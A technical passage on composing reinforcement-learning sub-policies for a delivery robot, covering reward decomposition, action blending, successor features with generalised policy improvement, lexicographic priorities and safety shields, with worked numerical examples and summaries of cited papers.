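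*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) gives a short proof that values add up exactly when they all describe the same policy. Laroche and colleagues prove that if every part sees the full state, this repair leads to the best policy for the weighted sum of rewards. This is because the parts' updates add up to the ordinary Q-learning update for a single agent with the summed reward, as an earlier version of their paper shows. In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) prove convergence for a broader family of methods that includes this one. Their conditions include learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace and a discount factor that all the parts share.

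Like any combination of sub-policies, the repaired sum can't beat the best single policy when the objectives' weights are fixed, but it can speed up learning and provide separate records.

Much of the speed comes from giving each part only the information it needs, and this removes the guarantee. If Deliver can't observe the battery level, it can't predict when the controller will turn back to the dock, so it has to estimate the controller's next action from what it does observe. Laroche and colleagues say they never saw training fail to converge in this situation, but they have no proof that it always will.

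The parts also stop being independent, because Deliver's values now depend on how the controller weighs Keep-clear and Save-charge. If the designer retrains Keep-clear or changes a weight, the controller's policy changes, and all the Q-values are out of date until every part relearns its own.

A second repair avoids this by having every part evaluate a policy that picks each action with equal probability:

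Qⱼ(s, a) ← rⱼ + γ × the average of Qⱼ(s′, a′) over all actions a′.

In the two-goal case, the state is worth about 0.95 under random actions. Waiting scores 0.9 times that, or about 0.86, which is again less than 1. Although these values assume random actions, the controller picks the action with the highest total at each step. Van Seijen and colleagues were surprised by how well this worked in many navigation tasks. This approach also gave HRA's best results on the fruit-collecting task.

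But in theory the resulting agent is only guaranteed to do better than random actions. It does badly near danger because the values don't reflect the controller's skill. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge that the agent would refuse to cross because random steps would probably take it over the edge. Keep-clear, if trained this way, might refuse to pass someone in a wide corridor.

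| Policy that each part evaluates | Value of waiting in the two-goal case | Converges if parts see only some of the state? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own best policy | 1.8 | Yes | May get stuck in attractors |
| The controller's policy | 0.9 | Not guaranteed | Optimal if every part sees the full state |
| Random actions | 0.86 | Yes | Better than random, poor near danger |

Each "yes" in the table holds only if a part's limited view is enough to predict its own next state and the part uses a learning algorithm that would converge in a single agent.

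### The Pac-Boy experiment

Laroche and colleagues compared the three kinds of values in the full Pac-Boy game. The maze has 76 positions, and the player has four possible moves. At the start of each game, each of the 75 positions other than the player's contains a fruit with probability one half. Two ghosts move at random. The player earns 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 for touching a ghost, and the game ends after the last fruit or 300 steps. The highest possible score is 37.5 on average, and a random player scores about −80.

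Each fruit position had its own part, which received only the player's position as input and so had 76 states to learn. Each ghost also had its own part, which received the player's position and that ghost's. The researchers trained each agent for a million steps and tested it on 80 games after every 20,000 steps. For comparison, they trained two agents without separate parts, a linear Q-learner and a DQN.

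| Agent | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear Q-learning | Worst of all |
| DQN | Stopped improving at about 20 points |
| Parts evaluate their own policies, γ = 0.9 | Barely better than linear Q-learning |
| Parts evaluate their own policies, γ = 0.4 | Near-optimal |
| Parts evaluate random actions, γ = 0.9 | Closer than the DQN, but rarely ate every fruit |
| Parts evaluate the controller's policy, γ = 0.9 | Near-optimal |

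In the third row, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It dodged the ghost perfectly but collected little. The theory had predicted this failure from γ and the number of actions, so the experiment is fairly strong evidence that attractors are a practical problem.

Lowering γ to 0.4 avoided the problem, and the resulting agent learned slightly faster and finished games about 20 steps sooner than the one whose parts evaluated the controller's policy. Going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in Pac-Boy, so an agent with such a short horizon loses little. Evaluating their own best policies may also have helped the ghost parts. When a ghost part does this, its values assume that the agent will escape when it is next to a ghost. The agent can do so because the part's large penalty dominates the sum there. When the parts evaluated the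 controller's policy instead, the ghost parts' inputs didn't include the fruits, so they couldn't predict the next move. This made the agent more cautious, and it had some trouble with the last few fruits.

The researchers then added random noise to each part's reward at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1. At γ = 0.4, a fruit eaten on the sixth move is worth only 0.01, about the size of the smaller noise, whereas at γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.59. The agent whose parts evaluated the controller's policy did better with the larger noise than the γ = 0.4 agent did with the smaller noise. A low γ is therefore a poor general remedy, and it would be useless for the delivery robot, whose sensors are noisy and whose goals are hundreds of steps away.

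In the first version of the paper, a mixed design also did very well at high γ. Its ghost parts evaluated their own best policies, and its fruit parts evaluated the controller's policy. Attractors come from goals that pull in different directions, but the ghosts only push the player away. This suggests that Keep-clear could continue to evaluate its own policy while Deliver and Save-charge evaluate the controller's. One small maze is weak evidence for that, and the robot would need its own tests.

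The flawed values can be easier to learn from limited data. In a separate test on a five-by-five grid with five fruits, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks to predict different values from only 1,000 example states. Computing the true optimal return requires comparing the 120 orders in which the agent could collect the fruits, while the sum of own-best values requires only the distance to each fruit. The true return gave much better behaviour when predictions were perfect, but with the trained networks the simpler sum did better, and better still when the network predicted each fruit's value separately. The sum's performance tended to collapse as γ approached 1.

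### Later uses of the sum

Several later methods evaluate the controller's policy. According to *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021), RD² has almost the same structure as HRA, but every part's update uses the next action with the highest total value. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses the same kind of update for a robot that picks a point in an image as its action. Each part of the reward has a map of Q-values over the image, and the robot acts at the point with the highest total. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Q-decomposition with a form of Sarsa for tasks where each reward depends on its own part of the state.

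*A Visual Reinforcement Learning-Based Separate Primitive Policy for Peg-in-Hole Tasks* (2025) adds up two values for a robot, one for locating a hole and one for inserting a peg into it. Each value scores its own part of the action, so the two don't conflict over a single movement the way Deliver and Keep-clear do.

In some sums, the terms are learned rather than specified by a designer. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017), a team of agents receives one shared reward, and training determines how to split its value among them. *Composing Task Knowledge with Modular Successor Feature Approximators* (2023) also tries to discover the modules from the reward. An auditor can record the terms of such a sum, but can't assume that any of them corresponds to a named objective such as clearance.

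### What the recorded totals can show

When each term does belong to a named objective, the log can hold a table like the robot's for every decision. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, use such separate values to explain why an agent preferred one action to another. An auditor can also calculate how close a decision was. In the robot's table, going around the group scores 6 − 3w and returning to the dock scores 2 − w, where w is the weight on charge, so the robot would have turned back if w had been above 2. That threshold applies only to that decision. If the weight changed permanently and the parts evaluated the controller's policy, the Q-values would change too.

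Fatemi and Tavakoli warn that the separate values are meaningful only when the controller adds them up. The warning is fair during training, when the controller's choices keep changing and a value may combine forecasts for several policies. It seems too strong for a plain weighted sum once the choices have settled. If Deliver sees the full state and continues to learn, its value should approach the delivery return the whole robot will get. An auditor can test this by comparing the recorded forecasts with the deliveries that followed.

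Predicting the agent's behaviour is harder, because no single objective can rule out an action when the values are summed. If someone quadruples the delivery reward for urgent parcels, Deliver's values in the table become 36, 28 and 8. Driving through the group then scores 26 and going around it scores 24, so the robot drives through.

The designer can limit how much each part affects the sum by restricting the range of its values. Suppose the controller clips Deliver's values to between 0 and 10 and Save-charge's to between −5 and 0. Their combined value can then differ by at most 15 between any two movements. A weight of 3 on clearance raises Keep-clear's gap between driving through the group and going around it from 7 to 21, so the other two parts can't outweigh it. This protection depends on the accuracy of Keep-clear's estimates, and it doesn't apply where those estimates differ little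 between the movements. Fatemi and Tavakoli add that a large weight magnifies errors, so a small mistake in a heavily weighted part can outweigh everything else in the sum. A designer who wants clearance to come first in every case can keep the Q-values separate and rank the objectives strictly instead of adding the values.

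## Blending actions, and recombining policies through successor features

A controller can add up Q-values only if its sub-policies provide them. Many trained policies output just an action, or a probability for each action, so the controller has to blend those outputs directly.

### Averaging, mixing and multiplying

Suppose a trolley stands in the middle of the corridor, 2 metres ahead of the delivery robot, with room to pass on either side. Deliver steers 30 degrees to the left and Keep-clear steers 30 degrees to the right. Either heading would avoid the trolley, but their average is straight ahead, so a controller that averages them drives the robot into the trolley.

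Unequal weights don't necessarily help. If Deliver has weight w and Keep-clear has 1 − w, the robot's heading is

30w − 30(1 − w) = 60w − 30 degrees to the left.

If the robot's centre must be at least 0.55 metres to one side when it reaches the trolley, the robot needs a heading of at least about 15 degrees to either side. Every w between about 0.25 and 0.75 therefore leads to a collision, and a gate that moves smoothly from one policy to the other passes through that range. Averaging also weakens a command to stop. If Keep-clear outputs a speed of 0 and Deliver outputs 1 metre per second, equal weights give 0.5 metres per second.

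Other rules combine probabilities. Suppose the two policies choose among turning left, braking and turning right:

| | Left | Brake | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Keep-clear | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Equal mixture | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Normalised product | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The mixture averages the policies' probabilities for each action. This is the same as picking a policy at random and taking an action from it, so every movement is one that some policy could have made. But if the robot picks again at every step, its turns mostly cancel out, as with the repeated coin toss between the two wings, and it weaves towards the trolley.

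The product method multiplies the probabilities that the policies give each action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here the product is 0.01 for braking and 0 for each turn, so the robot always brakes, although each policy alone brakes only a tenth of the time. The result depends heavily on very small probabilities. If each policy gave 0.01 instead of 0 to the turn it avoids, and 0.89 instead of 0.9 to the turn it prefers, the robot would brake only 36% of the time and turn left or right 32% of the time each. If neither policy ever braked, all the products would be 0 and the controller would need another rule for choosing an action.

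Averaging assumes that everything between two acceptable actions is also acceptable. This is reasonable for two slightly different speeds but not for two ways round an obstacle. Mixing assumes that each policy's action is acceptable by itself and that the robot can change policies partway through a manoeuvre. Multiplying almost rules out any action that one policy gives a probability near zero. That can be a mistake, because a policy that has learned one good way round the trolley may give almost no probability to the other, equally safe way.

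### Gates in recent systems

In *RPG*, Xin, Bao and colleagues (2026) used a gate to combine four policies that make a humanoid robot punch, kick, jump and swing a sword. They trained each policy to imitate one skill. During training, they randomly interrupted one skill and started another from whatever position the robot had reached, so each policy practised taking over from the others. They then froze the policies and trained the gate, which gives each policy one weight for the upper body and another for the lower body. The commands to the robot's 23 joints are weighted sums of the policies' outputs. The gate's training also penalises sudden changes in torque.

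The researchers tried each of the 16 possible transitions between skills 20 times. On average, the robot completed 39% of them without falling when it switched directly between conventionally trained policies, and 81% with the new system. The success rate for the hardest transition, from jumping to kicking, rose from 5% to 75%. The new system differs in both its training and its gate, so these results don't show how much the gate helped the robot stay upright. The researchers also measured smoothness with and without the gate. The new training alone reduced the average joint acceleration around a transition by about 2%, and adding the gate reduced it by a further 11%. Two transitions, both ending in a punch, became slightly rougher with the gate.

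In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Language-Encoded Gated Policy Networks*, Arora (2025) computes the weights from a sentence that describes the task. A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the gate turns those into a weight for each sub-policy. The sub-policies and the gate normally train together. These are the success rates on sets of 10 and 50 simulated robot-arm tasks after 2 million steps per task:

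| Method | 10 tasks | 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary policy for all tasks | 45% | 30% |
| Best comparison method, which blends descriptions of the state | 82% | 56% |
| Language-conditioned gate | 86% | 64% |
| A separate agent for each task | 93% | 72% |

The gate's lead over the best comparison method was not statistically significant, and separate agents still did better. Arora also froze two policies, one trained to reach a red goal and the other to reach a blue goal at the opposite end of a T-shaped maze. Only the gate was then trained, on the task of visiting red and then blue. A fixed blend of the two policies could hardly do this, and Arora's plots show the dominant policy changing from place to place. But the algorithm as Arora describes it computes the weights from the sentence alone, which stays the same throughout. An auditor of such a gate would have to find out what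 other input made the weights change.

*Robust Exploration in Directed Controller Synthesis via Reinforcement Learning with Soft Mixture-of-Experts* (Ubukata, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixture differently, to guide the search for a controller. In controller synthesis, a program searches a model of a system for a controller that provably keeps certain rules, such as preventing collisions between aircraft waiting to land. The number of possible situations is enormous, so a learned policy picks which part of the model the program explores next. The researchers trained 60 such policies on small problems with two or three aircraft and up to three altitude levels, then tested them on 225 problems with up to 15 aircraft and 15 altitude levels.

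Each policy did well only on problems similar to its training problems. The mixture gives more weight to policies that solved similar problems quickly, and to those that are less uncertain and more decisive about the first step. It computes the weights once, keeps them fixed for the whole search, and always explores the option to which the mixture assigns the highest probability. Mixtures solved more problems than any single policy, but most of the gain came from the first one or two policies added, and larger mixtures took longer to compute each step. The researchers tested only this air-traffic problem and note that fixed weights may become unsuitable as the search proceeds.

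A learned blend is very safe to use here because it only guides the search, and the program accepts a controller only if it satisfies the rules in the model. A bad blend can waste time or prevent the search from finding a controller, but it can't make the program accept one that allows a collision. A gate that sends joint commands to a robot has no such check on its output.

### When smooth gating helps

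Smooth gating seems most useful when the policies' actions are already similar or when a sudden switch would cause harm. A humanoid robot can fall if its joint commands change abruptly, and a short overlap between two skills reduces that risk. Separate weights for the arms and legs also help, because one policy can keep the robot balanced while another starts to move its arms. Mixing works for the air-traffic search because all the policies have the same goal and the program can recover from a poor step.

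Blending actions is a poor choice when the policies offer different complete solutions, such as passing a trolley on the left or on the right. The designer can test for this by recording how far apart the policies' actions are and simulating the blended action wherever the gap is large. The controller could then blend similar actions and pick a single policy when they differ too much.

Some designs avoid blending. In *Learning Diverse Skills for Behavior Models with Mixture of Experts*, Shen, Ma and colleagues (2026) start from a related training problem, in which tasks learned by one network interfere with each other. They describe this as an averaging effect. Their gate sends each observation to a single expert, and training encourages the experts to specialise in different observations. They report better results than three comparison methods on eight simulated tasks, especially on tasks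 that need precision, such as hitting a block with a hammer. The experts share most of one network, so a tester could not run them separately as sub-policies.

### Combining what the skills aim at

*The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) argues for combining the goals of skills instead of their actions. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup from the side or from above. A blend of the two movements may miss the cup. If the robot instead adds the two skills' rewards together, the sum is still a reward for holding the cup, and either grasp earns it.

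In general, the designer gives each skill a reward signal and combines the signals with weights. With one signal for walking and another for grasping, weights of 1 and 1 reward doing both, while weights of 1 and −1 reward walking without grasping anything. Each new combination defines a new task, which would normally require training a new policy. Successor features and generalised policy improvement let the agent act on the new task immediately.

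### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features φ of each step:

r = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d.

For the delivery robot, the features could be parcels handed over, steps spent near people, and energy used. A policy's successor features ψ are the discounted totals of these features that it can expect:

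ψ(s, a) = E[φₜ₊₁ + γφₜ₊₂ + γ²φₜ₊₃ + … | state s, action a, then policy π].

The weights don't appear in this definition, so the designer can learn ψ once and calculate the policy's Q-value under any weights by a simple multiplication:

Q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a).

If energy becomes more expensive, only w changes. If the building or the robot changes, the designer has to learn ψ again.

A policy's successor features forecast every objective under that same policy, whereas the sums in the previous section could mix forecasts of different futures. Deliver's successor features, for example, include the energy that Deliver would use, even though its training ignored energy. With three policies and three features, this takes nine forecasts, while the simple sum takes three.

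### Generalised policy improvement

Now suppose the designer has several policies, π₁ to πₙ, and knows the Q-values of each under the current weights. Generalised policy improvement takes the action

π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

For each action, the controller finds the policy that would do best after that action, and then it picks the action with the highest result. The theorem is that the new policy does at least as well as every original policy, from every state and after any first action:

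Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a).

The argument resembles the one for interrupting options:

1. In any state, the agent could follow the best of the original policies from then on.
2. The rule picks an action that is worth at least as much, assuming the agent then follows one of the original policies.
3. In the next state, the agent chooses again. It could continue with that same policy, so it departs from it only for something worth at least as much.
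4. No step lowers the expected total, so neither does the whole sequence.

This also stops an agent from waiting forever between two goals. The controller now takes the maximum of the two policies' values for waiting instead of their sum, so going to a goal immediately scores higher than waiting.

### One decision worked through

Take the earlier policies North-only and South-only, which make deliveries to one wing each. The robot is leaving the depot and can use the direct corridor, which leads to either wing, or a busier ring corridor that passes through both. These are invented successor features, in the order north deliveries, south deliveries and clearance:

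| First action | Then North-only | Then South-only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct corridor | (10, 0, −1) | (0, 10, −1) |
| Ring corridor | (9, 4, −3) | (4, 9, −3) |

Each policy alone would take the direct corridor, because it leads to 10 deliveries in its own wing instead of 9. Suppose the weights are now 0.6 for the north wing, 0.4 for the south wing and 0.2 for clearance:

| First action | Then North-only | Then South-only | Maximum |
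|---|---|---|---|
| Direct corridor | 5.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| Ring corridor | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.4 |

The robot takes the ring corridor, which neither original policy would have chosen, so no controller that only switches between the two policies' actions could choose it.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees only the weighted total. In the example, the total rises from 5.8 to at least 6.4. But if the robot continues with North-only, its clearance is −3, while both original policies would have scored −1. If the building manager had set a minimum clearance of −2, the combination would violate it even though each original policy would meet it.

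A larger weight on clearance fixes this decision. With weight c, the direct corridor scores 6 − c and the ring corridor scores 7 − 3c, so the robot takes the direct corridor when c is above 0.5. But the same weight may not be enough in another state. A designer therefore can't assume that the combination will meet a limit just because each policy met it in testing.

Like the guarantees for options, the theorem concerns expected returns, so it doesn't guarantee the result of any single trip. It also doesn't guarantee the best possible result for the new weights. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that successor features let an agent quickly evaluate known policies under a new reward, but don't directly give it an optimal policy.

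A further theorem in the paper by Barreto, Dabney and colleagues limits how far the result can fall below the optimum. If the original policies are optimal for weights w₁ to wₙ and the Q-values are exact, the loss under new weights w is at most

2/(1 − γ) × (largest size of φ) × (distance from w to the nearest wⱼ).

If γ = 0.99, the features have size at most 1 and the distance is 0.05, the loss is at most 10, which is a useful limit when returns can reach 100. At a distance of 0.5, the limit is 100, which is uninformative.

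Weighted sums also can't express every preference. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three workers who share three tasks involving a toxic substance. On the most toxic task, the most skilled worker would receive about 17.5 units a day, and the others 28 and 56. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units in a day and around 400 in a month. The employer can avoid harmful days only by always giving this task to the most skilled worker, who would then receive 525 units in a 30-day month.

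Successor features can handle the daily harm because it depends on a single step, so the designer can calculate it at each step and add it as another feature. The monthly harm depends on the total, and the method can only multiply totals by weights, so it can't make the penalty rise sharply at 400. A designer could solve this by adding the running dose to the state and a feature for monthly harm on the last day, but this makes the learning problem larger. The same applies to a rule that each wing must get at least four deliveries a day.

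### The Option Keyboard

With fixed weights, the robot applies the same trade-off everywhere. It may be better to give charge little weight when the battery is full and a lot when it is nearly empty. The Option Keyboard adds a learned controller that sets the weights. The name compares each known skill to a piano key and each combination of skills to a chord.

In the original version, the controller picks a set of weights, which generalised policy improvement uses to select actions. One of the available actions is to stop. When stopping has the highest value, the controller picks new weights for the new state. To the controller, a set of weights is an action that lasts a varying amount of time, much like an option.

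Barreto and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent had to keep two nutrients within certain limits by collecting three kinds of food. The agent learned one skill for seeking each nutrient. The controller could give each nutrient a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which makes eight combinations, excluding the one where both weights are zero. Training a separate skill for every combination becomes impractical with more nutrients, since ten would allow more than 59,000. The researchers compared the keyboard with an agent that could only switch between the two skills and another that used single moves. The better of those two varied with the nutrient limits, but the keyboard worked well under both sets of limits tested.

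In the other test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a target that kept moving. It learned to walk in three directions, 120 degrees apart, and the keyboard combined these skills so that it could walk in any direction. Agents that could combine the skills did much better than one that could only switch between them. Performance got worse when the researchers replaced generalised policy improvement with a weighted sum of the skills' own values, similar to the sums in the previous section. This is fairly direct evidence against adding values from different policies, though it comes from one task.

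The improvement theorem applies to each combined skill under the weights that define it, but it doesn't guarantee that the controller picks good weights for the overall task. The controller's weights are also harder to interpret than an operator's stated preferences. For example, the controller might give clearance no weight in an empty corridor simply because this produces the right movement there. An auditor therefore needs both the operator's weights and those the controller sent to the keyboard.

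### Which policies the keyboard needs

A keyboard can only produce movements that its policies' successor features make available. One safe choice would be a set that contains an optimal policy for every possible weighting, called a convex coverage set. But the size of this set often grows exponentially with the number of features. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, look for a smaller set, which they call a behaviour basis. Their controller can change the weights at every step:

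π(s) = the action a with the highest value of maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · ω(s, w).

Here w is the trade-off the operator wants, and ω is the learned function that turns it into weights for the current state. If ω always returns w unchanged, this is ordinary generalised policy improvement.

The method, OKB, builds the set step by step:

1. It trains one policy, for example with equal weights on all the features.
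2. It trains ω to use the available policies for a selection of trade-offs.
3. It checks whether some action would do better than anything the keyboard can select. If so, the keyboard can't produce the optimal policy for that trade-off.
4. It trains a new policy for one such trade-off, removes any policies it no longer needs, and repeats the process until it finds no more gaps.

OKB doesn't have to check every trade-off, because the largest gap is always at a weighting where the best known policies tie. If the only known policies are North-only and South-only, they tie when the two wings are weighted equally, and each scores 5. A policy that makes 6 deliveries to each wing would score 6 at that weighting. OKB first checks whether the keyboard can already produce that policy by changing the weights as the robot moves, and trains a new policy only if it can't.

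Alegre and colleagues prove that the final set is no larger than the convex coverage set and that the keyboard can then act optimally for every weighting of the features. They also prove that the keyboard can solve some tasks that no fixed weighting describes, provided that the best action in each state is one that an optimal policy for some weighting would take. It might therefore be able to reproduce the earlier policy with 4 deliveries to each wing, if the state records which deliveries the robot has made. The proofs assume optimal policies and a fully trained ω, which neural networks trained on a limited budget only approximate.

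In experiments with 15 random seeds, Alegre and colleagues gave every method the same number of interactions per round, and OKB had to use half of its interactions to train ω. In a mining task with three features, OKB came close to the best possible performance with only two or three policies. In a robot-arm task with two to eight features, OKB's lead over a method based on fixed weights grew as the number of features increased. Its lead over a version that picked new training tasks at random shrank, so careful selection of tasks mattered less with more features.

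They also tested a grid task where the agent had to collect every item of one type before any of the other. OKB solved it faster than an earlier method that trains one policy per feature, while a standard deep Q-network trained from scratch failed. On a simulated motorway, they recorded which policy gave the highest value at each step. One policy was active for the first ten steps while the car accelerated, another took over when the car moved into the right-hand lane, and the first became active again ten steps later. Such a record is fairly easy to read, but the policy that gave the highest value for the chosen action would not necessarily have chosen that action itself.

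### Features and estimates

All these methods depend on the features. If no feature measures whether the robot is blocking a fire exit, no weighting can directly discourage it from doing so. Mertens and colleagues note that with a feature for every state, any reward could be written as a weighted sum, but a realistic task has far too many states for this. A network can also learn the features. Alegre and colleagues cite one extension of the keyboard, the Successor Features Keyboard, which learns the features and the successor features together. This saves the designer work, but an operator can't easily set a weight on a learned feature without knowing what it measures.

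The estimates also have to be accurate. If every Q-value is within ε of the truth, the guarantee weakens to

Q(s, a) ≥ maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) − 2ε/(1 − γ).

In the corridor example, errors of slightly more than 0.3 in opposite directions would reverse the choice. With ε = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the theorem allows the combined policy to do up to 60 points worse than the best original one, far more than any value in the example. Actual losses may be much smaller, but the designer has to measure them. Taking the maximum also tends to select overestimates, and adding more policies makes this more likely.

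A tester can check the successor features by running each original policy separately and comparing the forecast totals with the totals it achieves. The combined agent's own totals are a poor test because the agent may switch policies at the next step and produce a different balance of objectives from the one forecast.

### Several decision-makers

The theorem also assumes that the environment stays the same and that a single controller picks the whole action. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?*, examine what happens when several agents each apply generalised policy improvement separately. Suppose two delivery robots can each use a lift or a ramp, and the lift holds only one robot. They have two joint policies:

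| Joint policy | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 takes the lift | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Robot 2 takes the lift | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Each robot's highest value is 5, for taking the lift while the other uses the ramp. If each robot chooses by itself, both drive to the lift and block each other. If they earn 1 point each as a result, their total of 2 is far below that of either original policy. Zhao and Li prove that such a loss can happen even when each agent's reward depends only on its own actions, because the other agents' new choices can change the situations that agent faces later.

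If the whole team switches between joint policies together, the guarantee holds again, as long as the values are correct. But the team can then only pursue combinations of goals that a stored joint policy already covers. Zhao and Li therefore trained a controller that observes the whole team and then picks a policy for each agent. In a simulation of traffic lights with nearly 200 agents, it improved traffic flow and reduced delays compared with both independent and synchronised switching, and performed about as well as policies retrained for each objective. The guarantee could also fail within one robot if separate controllers for its wheels and arm each recombined their own policies.

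## Giving one objective priority or a veto

When the controller added up Q-values, quadrupling the delivery reward sent the robot straight through a group of people. A designer can prevent this by ranking the objectives or by giving one of them a veto. With a ranking, the controller compares the sub-policies' Q-values one objective at a time. A veto blocks any action that breaks a written rule, whatever its Q-values are.

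### Strict priority with a tolerance

The most important objective first removes every action that is too much worse than its best one, and the next objective chooses among those left. The designer sets a tolerance, ε, to define "too much". Objective 1 keeps action a in state s if

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ ε₁,

where the maximum is over all actions a′. Take the robot's earlier decision, with clearance first, delivery second and a tolerance of 1:

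| Movement | Keep-clear | Gap to its best | Kept? | Deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the group | −8 | 8 | No | 9 |
| Around the group | −1 | 1 | Yes | 7 |
| Back to the dock | 0 | 0 | Yes | 2 |

Deliver picks the route around the group. Quadrupling the delivery reward doesn't change this, because Keep-clear has already removed the route through the group. The tolerance matters much more. At 0.5, the robot returns to the dock still carrying the parcel, and at 8 it drives through the group.

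The order of the lower objectives also matters. Suppose Save-charge comes second, also with a tolerance of 1. Its values are −3 for the way around and −1 for the other remaining movement, so it removes the way around and leaves Deliver with only one option.

### Reusing sub-policies under a ranking

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, apply this rule to continuous actions such as a robot arm's joint commands. Their method, PSQD, writes the ranking as a sum:

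Q(s, a) = ln c₁(s, a) + … + ln cₙ₋₁(s, a) + Qₙ(s, a).

Each c is 1 if that objective keeps the action and 0 if it doesn't. Since ln 1 is 0 and ln 0 counts as minus infinity, a single 0 from a higher objective rules an action out, and otherwise the total is the lowest objective's Q-value. The agent picks each remaining action with a probability proportional to exp(Qₙ). In the robot's case, Qₙ is 5 higher for going around than for returning to the dock, so going around is about 148 times as likely. Training rewards some randomness so that each sub-policy discovers many near-best actions and leaves more of them for the objectives below it.

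The designer can build such an agent from sub-policies that already exist:

1. Train each sub-policy alone on its own reward, and keep the training data.
2. Combine them with the formula above. The agent can act at once, without further training.
3. Retrain the sub-policies in order, starting with the second, using only the actions that the higher objectives keep.

The third step corrects the Q-values for lower-priority objectives, which are at first computed as if the sub-policy could take any action later. The correction can run entirely on the old data, once the program has discarded every recorded step whose action a higher-priority objective forbids.

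Rietz and colleagues tested this in a flat world with an arch-shaped obstacle and a goal above it. The untrained combination never hit the obstacle, but it sometimes drove into the arch and got stuck because the goal policy still assigned a high value to driving straight up. After retraining, with or without new experience, the agent drove out and around, and scored about as well as a standard path-planning algorithm. In a comparison with five other methods, only PSQD kept collisions at zero while learning to reach the goal. The methods that failed to do both included a version of PSQD with a penalty in place of the ban. Some of the others reached the goal faster by driving through the obstacle.

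In a simulation, PSQD moved a robot arm around a forbidden block even before retraining, while an agent that added the two Q-values moved the arm through it. These simulated tasks are simple, but they test the central claim directly. However, the zero collisions were observed with well-trained Q-values. If Keep-clear's estimates are wrong, the ranking enforces the wrong limit.

### What a tolerance lets through

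A tolerance can resemble a weight because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Rietz and colleagues argue that a ranking doesn't depend on that scale, but this is only true of the lowest objective, which has no tolerance. Doubling the number of decisions per second doubles the clearance penalties, so the gaps become 16, 2 and 0. With a tolerance of 1, the agent now goes back to the dock.

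They acknowledge that tolerances are hard to choose, and suggest inspecting the Q-values in important states to find a number that excludes the unwanted actions. In the robot's decision, any tolerance from 1 to just under 8 gives the same result. A tolerance of 4 also leaves room for error, because if each estimate is within 1 of the truth, the gap between two estimates is off by at most 2. Unlike a weight, the tolerance caps how much clearance one decision can give up, however much delivery would gain.

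But the cap applies to one decision, and the robot makes ten a second. Suppose it is within a metre of someone and could move away. Staying for one more step costs 1 point of clearance, which a tolerance of 1 allows. At the next step the same comparison gives the same answer, so the robot may follow that person around the building. If Q₁ assumes that the robot will act for clearance alone afterwards, the total loss can reach

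ε/(1 − γ),

or 100 at γ = 0.99, which is as bad as never leaving the person's side. Rietz and colleagues start from a definition that limits the loss of the whole policy, but find it impractical to compute and apply the limit state by state instead. A designer could add the time already spent near people to the state and shrink the tolerance as that time grows.

### Shields and fallback policies

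A shield works from a stated rule instead of a learned value. It can remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or check the chosen action and replace it if it is forbidden. A fallback policy takes over for longer. A recovery policy is a fallback that returns the agent to a state where its usual policy can continue.

To know which actions to block, the shield needs a model of what happens next. Suppose the rule is that the robot must be standing still before it and a person can touch. The shield has to start braking at a distance of

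v·t + v²/(2b) + u·(t + v/b),

where v is the robot's speed, t the delay before the brakes act, b the braking rate and u the fastest that a person might approach. With v = 1 metre per second, t = 0.1 seconds, b = 1 metre per second squared and u = 1.5 metres per second, that comes to 2.25 metres. At half the speed it is about 1.08 metres. A shield that waited until the person was a metre away would be too late in both cases.

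The robot starts where it can still stop in time. The shield allows an action only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise makes the robot brake. So the robot never reaches a state where braking is too late. This guarantee covers every run, unlike the theorems about average returns, and holds whatever Deliver has learned. It doesn't hold if someone runs at 3 metres per second, the floor is wet or the sensors miss a person. It also doesn't stop people from walking into a stationary robot.

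Some tasks have no such model. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), a paper on legged robots, notes that nobody can guarantee safety at every step of training without prior knowledge of the dynamics. It aims instead to minimize falls.

### Experts in layers on a simulated highway

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) combines a written rule with eleven learned experts. At each step the car can go faster, hold its speed, slow down or change lanes. The rule checks the gaps to four vehicles: the ones in front and behind in the car's own lane, and the ones in front and behind in the next lane. A gap passes if the vehicle behind could avoid a crash even if the one in front braked as hard as it could. A 16-row table lists the allowed actions for each combination of passed and failed checks.

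The first expert can propose all four actions. Below it are four experts that each lack one action, and below those are six that each lack two. Suppose only the gap in front is too short, so the table allows slowing down and changing lanes:

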